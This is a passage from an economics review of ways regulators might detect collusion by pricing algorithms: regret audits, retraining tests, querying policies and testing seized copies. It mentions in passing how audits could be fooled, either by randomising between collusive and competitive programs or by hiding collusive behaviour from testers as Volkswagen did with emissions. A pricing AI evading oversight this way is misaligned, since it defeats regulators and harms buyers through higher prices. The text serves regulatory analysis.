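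*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) restates the guarantee that, with enough data, the test will very probably pass a seller whose regret is below a chosen target and fail one whose regret is more than twice the target. If every seller's true regret shrinks towards zero, the pattern of prices approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which no seller gains by replacing any of the prices it charges. A pass covers only the recorded run. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) points out that a seller could toss a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and would pass whenever the competitive one ran.

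The next table shows the measure applied to the standard logit market, assuming unlimited data and a regret limit of 0.01. Unit cost is 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Seller under audit | Regret per period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charges 1.78, as does its rival, and both use grim trigger | 0.03 | Fails |
| Charges 1.78, as does its rival, and neither has tried undercutting | 0.03 | Fails |
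| Always charges 1.63 against a learner that charges 1.54 | 0.015 | Fails |
| Learns to charge 1.54 against a rival that always charges 1.63 | 0 | Passes |
| Competes at 1.78 with a true cost of 1.35 | 0 | Passes |
| Charges 1.78, but the auditor considers a cost of 1.35 plausible | 0 | Passes |

The audit gives the same result for grim trigger and ignorance because its calculation ignores how the rival would respond to a price cut. It therefore detects uncompetitive prices, whatever keeps them high. A seller that was merely bad at optimising would also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that a firm has no good business reason to use a program that optimises badly.

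A more serious weakness is that the auditor doesn't know the seller's cost. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers that were memoryless Q-learners, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed.

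The original audit also required the program to give every price some chance of being charged in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For any price the seller never charged, the auditor instead makes the worst-case assumption that it would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller did charge. A program that has settled on one price below the top of the grid will fail even if that price is competitive, because the auditor must assume that a higher price would have sold just as much.

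A seller can avoid this by experimenting, but the guarantee then needs an enormous amount of data. With 15 possible prices, prices chosen at random 10 percent of the time, a target regret of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the 2025 formula gives about 3.6 trillion periods. That many periods is enough for the guarantee, but far fewer may also be enough. Hartline and colleagues recommend the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

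Courthoud uses one firm's records differently, in a variant of the test that retrains an agent against a fixed rival. This variant retrains a copy of the firm's program on the firm's most recent recorded states and profits, which reflect how rivals responded. In Courthoud's simulations, the copy learned to exploit the rival when the original programs had been colluding, but did not change its strategy much when they had been competing.

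The two methods would be more informative together. High regret means that a price cut would be profitable if rivals ignored it. If retraining finds no profitable plan, that suggests the rivals' responses deter the cut. However, a settled seller's records contain few price cuts and hardly any long ones, so the retrained copy may miss a profitable plan because it has too little data to learn from.

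### Querying and disturbing a running system

If an authority can query the programs, it doesn't have to wait for a price cut. In the standard experiment, asking each program for its price in all 225 states reveals both policies completely. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use the answers to map how each state leads to the next. They expect punishment to create a bottleneck, with many departures from the high price passing through the same low-price state on the way back, and few states leading directly back.

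Across the 1,800 trained pairs, the profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the largest bottleneck and −0.67 with the number of states leading directly into the settled path. Neither measure requires knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

A bottleneck is still only a reason to investigate further, because low prices almost everywhere off the path could produce one even if those prices are an accident of learning. The measures also miss grim trigger, because they are based only on the largest basin of attraction. In a three-price game, Eschenbaum and Meylahn classified 28 of the 101 equilibria as competitive by looking at that basin, but 27 of the 28 also contained a separate high-price state that grim trigger protected. An authority that could also estimate demand and costs would do better to calculate the best-response gain from the same answers.

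The number of queries grows quickly with memory. With two sellers and a memory of eight periods of prices, there would be 15¹⁶ states, more than six quintillion. Real programs probably use a compressed record of the past, but the authority would have to know what that record contains. It would also have to check that the program it queries is the one setting prices in the market.

Disturbing the live market avoids that last problem because the real rivals and buyers take part. The authority could have one seller cut its price at randomly chosen times, so that the cuts did not coincide with changes in cost or demand, and compare its rivals' prices then with their prices at other times. But each cut could cost the seller money, and the rivals' programs might learn from the experiment while it was running.

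### Testing a copy of the program

Because US law targets agreements, the mechanism behind high prices can matter in court. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful", as Hartline and colleagues recount. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but only if some of it tends to rule out independent action. A pricing rule that makes sense only as retaliation might help show an agreement, whereas sellers that never discovered undercutting have not agreed to anything. The Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, relies on communication instead. Hartline and colleagues quote Attorney General Merrick Garland's allegation that the software lets landlords "share confidential, competitively sensitive information and align their rents".

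Harrington discusses examining a pricing program by reading its code or by running it on simulated inputs. According to Clark and Ershov, he and Calvano are among the economists who think authorities should examine pricing rules rather than communication. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging any program that responds to price cuts with a trigger strategy.

Checking only what information a program uses would not be enough. Harrington suggested that, in a market as simple as the one in the standard experiment, the law could prohibit programs from basing prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud's self-punishing programs would comply with that rule and still charge high prices.

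An authority with the training code could retrain the program without memory, with no weight on future profit, or with more exploration, and see whether prices fell. This would show what the code tends to produce, but identical settings can lead to different policies, so the authority would also need the trained policy to find out what the deployed program learned.

Simulated tests can also miss the conditions under which a program colludes. Hartline and colleagues point out that real pricing programs receive far too many kinds of input for testers to try them all, and that a firm could hide collusive behaviour from testers, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

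The choice of partner matters at least as much. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that trained agents mostly stop cooperating when paired with unfamiliar agents. An authority that tested a seized program against a stand-in could therefore conclude that it priced almost competitively, even though it kept prices high with its real rival. Changing some of the rivals can also alter how the whole market behaves. In Lee's four-seller markets, two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling, whichever models the other two used.

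The authority would need copies of all the competing programs from the same date and a realistic model of the buyers. If the model underestimated how many customers a price cut attracts, it would understate the gain from undercutting. A response too weak to deter undercutting in the real market would then look like an effective punishment.
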